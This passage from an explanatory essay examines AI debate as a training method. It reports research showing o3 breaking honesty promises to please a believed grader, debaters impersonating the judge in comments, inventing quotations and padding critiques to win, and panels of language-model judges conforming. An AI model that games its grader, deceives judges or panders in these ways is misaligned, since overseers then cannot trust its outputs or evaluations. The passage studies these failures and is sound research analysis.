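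*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found signs of the more general skill. The researchers studied OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at different points in a training run meant to make it more capable, with no safety training. A model that acts to please its grader is hard to tell from one that acts as its developers intend, because graders usually reward what developers intend. To separate these, the researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

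Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The effect of beliefs about the grader therefore grew from 16 points early in training to 78 points later on.

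The researchers found a similar trend with harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The grader's supposed preferences were invented, so o3 seems to have learned to act on whatever it believed its grader wanted, rather than just repeat a habit that had been rewarded before.

A debater with this disposition would have a reason to tailor as soon as it worked out the judge's politics. However, Højmark and colleagues gave the model its beliefs about the grader, and the model was writing code, not debating. We don't know how well a debater would work out a person's loyalties from a few questions. The 9% figure is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a debater might stop pandering if it believed that judges penalized pandering.

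### What an opponent changes during training

An opponent might stop a system from exploiting its judge by pointing out flaws in the system's arguments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested this on competition-style mathematics problems. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge did not see the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

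In the version without debate, a player called Alice wrote a solution and the judge assessed it eight times. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in Alice's favour, so six out of eight earned 0.75. In the debate version, a second player called Bob criticised the solution before the judge decided, and Bob's reward was the share of verdicts against Alice. The same model learned both roles. Bob gained whenever the judge rejected the solution, even if it was right.

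Without an opponent, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain at the peak is small, but avoiding the later decline matters more, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

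When trained without an opponent, Alice learned crude tricks, such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. It did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as the judge checked less. Alice did not develop these tricks in debate, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

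These results depended on restricting Bob. The researchers limited its critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward when it exceeded the limit. In early experiments without a limit, Bob exploited the judge's preference for length by writing longer and longer critiques, and won almost every debate. Accuracy then collapsed, according to the researchers' post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. With current models, the researchers consider judge hacking "the default outcome" of debate training unless something restricts the players. But a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake.

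Even with a limit, Bob put claims in bold and capital letters and raised trivial objections to the wording of problems. After training, Kenton and colleagues saw the same behaviour whether Bob's instructions were to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against Alice. Simply telling debaters not to tailor is therefore unlikely to work if tailoring wins debates.

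Two further experiments bear on whether training favours the truth. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, it still learned in training to solve the problems correctly, apparently because that was an easier way to win. But when they rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, Bob improved only slowly, even though the same model could be trained to recognise correct solutions itself. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or that the judge was too hard to sway. An honest debater could have the same difficulty learning to persuade a judge of an unwelcome answer.

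Kenton and colleagues also trained on a fifth of the problems and found that winning the judge's approval carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did, perhaps because a judge's weaknesses stay much the same while each problem needs its own mathematics. Tailoring could carry over in a similar way, since a debater can use an appeal to self-reliance in debates about masks, diets and vaccines but has to learn the evidence on each separately. This would make tailoring attractive to both sides, especially to a debater with little evidence to offer.

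Mathematics is a favourable test for debate because whether a step is correct doesn't depend on the judge's politics. The researchers expect judges to find sycophantic or merely plausible arguments harder to detect on subjective questions. After training, they plan to use only Alice's opening solution and discard Bob, the other debater. Bob's tricks would then matter mainly through their effect on Alice's training. But if Alice learned to tailor its opening answer to the judge, it might also tailor its answers to the public.

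Retraining the judge could partly substitute for an opponent. In image-identification experiments, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* found that a fixed judge became less accurate in consultancy as the AI grew more capable, while its accuracy in debate stayed level. When the judge learned alongside the debaters, debate and consultancy did about equally well. Developers can retrain a language model judge this way if they know the right answers to enough practice questions. Teaching people to recognise each new appeal would be much slower.

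### Controlling what debaters know about the judge

The simplest remedy is to hide who the judge is, as Carro and colleagues did by withholding judges' beliefs from the debaters. This stops a debater from tailoring an argument to the judge, but it also stops an honest debater from reframing an unwelcome truth. In the illustrative model used earlier, when the truth clashes with the judge's identity, hiding that identity prevents a seven-point loss of accuracy if tailoring mostly helps the welcome answer, but gives up a seven-point gain if tailoring mostly helps the unwelcome one.

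Even when a judge's profile is hidden, a debater can learn from training what most judges in the pool like, and can learn about an individual judge from their questions. Developers could stop judges from asking questions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, left questions out after preliminary experiments with a language-model judge found no clear effect on accuracy. Removing questions may hurt human judges more, because in Irving and Askell's informal debates, a judge's questions seemed to help the honest side find and correct misunderstandings. As a compromise, developers could have another model reword the questions to remove clues about the judge.

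Alternatively, developers could give both debaters the same information about the judge. This removes any advantage from better access, and Rahman and colleagues' simulated judges were about as accurate when both debaters knew the persona as when neither did. But one debater could still benefit more from the information if its answer is easier to fit to the judge. The judge also has to give up some privacy to two systems trained to persuade.

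Speaking order can give one debater an advantage even when both have the same information. Google DeepMind's post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes Bob's advantage to seeing Alice's solution before replying to it. A debater who speaks second could likewise see which of the judge's values its opponent has appealed to and choose a better appeal. Having both sides write at once, as in the debates by Carro and colleagues, removes this advantage within each round, but each debater then has to wait until the next round to answer a new point.

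### Exposing or removing the framing

A debater could point out the other side's tailoring to the judge. In the debate about cloth masks, the honest debater might say, "My opponent has praised your independence three times and has not mentioned a filtration test." The judge can check this claim against the transcript, unlike a vague accusation of manipulation.

Whether accusing an opponent of pandering would help depends on the judge checking the accusation. Elasky and colleagues studied debates about computer code and visual logic puzzles in which a critic could agree or disagree with a proposed answer. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, with judges accepting wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge did much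 less checking of its own once a critic was present, treating the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a judge who merely notes an accusation of pandering would probably gain little.

Accusing an opponent of pandering uses up words, and training might turn the accusation into a standard trick for both sides. By the end of training, Bob rarely conceded that a solution was correct, and a debater that gained from the accusation would probably make it whether or not it was true. In the detective-story debates, judges who noticed a trick were no better at finding the culprit.

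Developers could have another model restate both arguments in neutral terms before the judge reads them, instead of relying on the opponent. The restatement would keep the claims and evidence but drop the praise, local vocabulary and appeals to loyalty. It could not remove tailoring in the choice of evidence, because a neutral summary of misleadingly selected facts is still misleading. The rewriting model might also be biased or omit an important detail.

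An honest debater would also lose the ability to reframe its arguments here, but it might remain almost as persuasive, since Kodapanakkal and colleagues found that practical arguments persuaded people about as well as moral ones. But limits on how a system writes can have unexpected effects. Kenton and colleagues had Alice, without an opponent, present solutions in short numbered steps to make them easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than with ordinary solutions. The researchers suspect that following the format distracted the model from the mathematics.

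Software can also check quotations against their source and mark false ones, which would stop one trick that emerged in training. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Giving Alice a turn to reply raised accuracy close to that of ordinary debate under the normal judge.

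Checking quotations from outside sources is harder to do well. Developers have to decide which sources to include, and a sceptical judge may distrust both the sources and the program that checks them. If developers include only sources they trust, an honest debater might be unable to quote the one source the judge would have believed.

People could also read samples of debates and look for manipulation. They would probably miss much of it, because training rewards the tricks that go unnoticed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes this argument about AI systems that do safety research. It predicts that their mistakes will be concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

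### Panels of judges with different loyalties

An appeal that pleases one judge may annoy another, so a panel could make tailoring harder. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

The illustrative model shows how much difference the mix of judges could make. Suppose three judges vote independently, the majority decides, and the truth clashes with the identity of all three. The panel is right 59% of the time when neither debater tailors, but only 41% of the time when the dishonest debater alone tailors and gains 0.5 in log-odds with each judge. If one judge is replaced by someone whose identity fits the truth, accuracy is 71% without tailoring. It falls to 59%, still above chance, when the dishonest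 debater tailors its case to the other two, assuming the third judge is unmoved.

When the truth suits every judge on a uniform panel and nobody tailors, replacing one judge with someone whose identity clashes with the truth lowers accuracy from 91% to 83%. Developers can't avoid this by choosing a different panel for each question, because they don't know in advance which answer is true.

Carro and colleagues tested panels of judges in their debates about science and technology. In some conditions, they calculated votes from the judges' separate answers. In others, the judges discussed the debate and then answered again. The voting rows in the table show group decisions, while the discussion rows show individual answers.

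| How people judged | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | No discussion |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | No discussion |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two language models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the gains from voting were statistically significant. Weighted voting finished highest, but it also started higher, and both kinds of vote improved by about 19 points. Giving confident judges more influence therefore didn't make the debate more useful. It may have helped the final verdict slightly, because confidence was a fairly good guide to accuracy in this study. After reading a debate, people across the debate and discussion conditions answered correctly 61% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100.

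On politically charged questions, confidence may reflect loyalty more than knowledge. If so, weighting votes by confidence would give the most influence to the judges most pleased by a flattering argument. Carro and colleagues avoided such questions, and their debaters knew nothing about the judges. Their results therefore show that voting can help people judge debates, but not that it resists tailoring.

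Panels of language models did worse. Voting did not significantly improve accuracy for panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, to which the researchers had assigned a mixture of true and false beliefs. When the copies had to discuss the debate and reach a consensus, the discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority.

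Conformity matters more in these uniform panels because correct minorities gave in more often than mistaken ones. In three-judge panels that were not required to agree, 25.8% of minority judges assigned true beliefs gave up the right answer, while 17.7% of those assigned false beliefs adopted it. A dishonest debater facing such a panel might need to persuade only two judges, who could then persuade the third.

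Discussion improved accuracy in panels that mixed different models and personas, most clearly in those with seven judges, where it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. In uniform panels of that size, discussion slightly lowered accuracy. Carro and colleagues changed the models and the personas together, so either could explain the improvement, and they did not test voting in mixed panels. In *Judging with Many Minds*, however, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that debate among language-model judges amplified biases such as favouring longer answers.

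Adding more judges of the same kind is a poor substitute for variety. Increasing panels from three to seven judges brought no significant gain in experiments by Carro and colleagues, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that asking a language model for repeated verdicts adds little when its errors are correlated. How a panel combines its scores also matters, because a single corrupted judge can distort a simple average without limit. *RoPoLL*, a method for combining scores from language-model judges, uses a more robust average that tolerates corruption in up to half the panel, but it would not help if a debater had won over most of the judges with the same appeal.

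A diverse panel also costs more to recruit, and if the same groups always formed the majority, training would reward appeals to them and teach debaters to ignore everyone else. To prevent this, developers would have to vary the mix of judges between debates without telling the debaters who was on the panel. An honest debater would again be unable to choose the framing that a particular judge needed.
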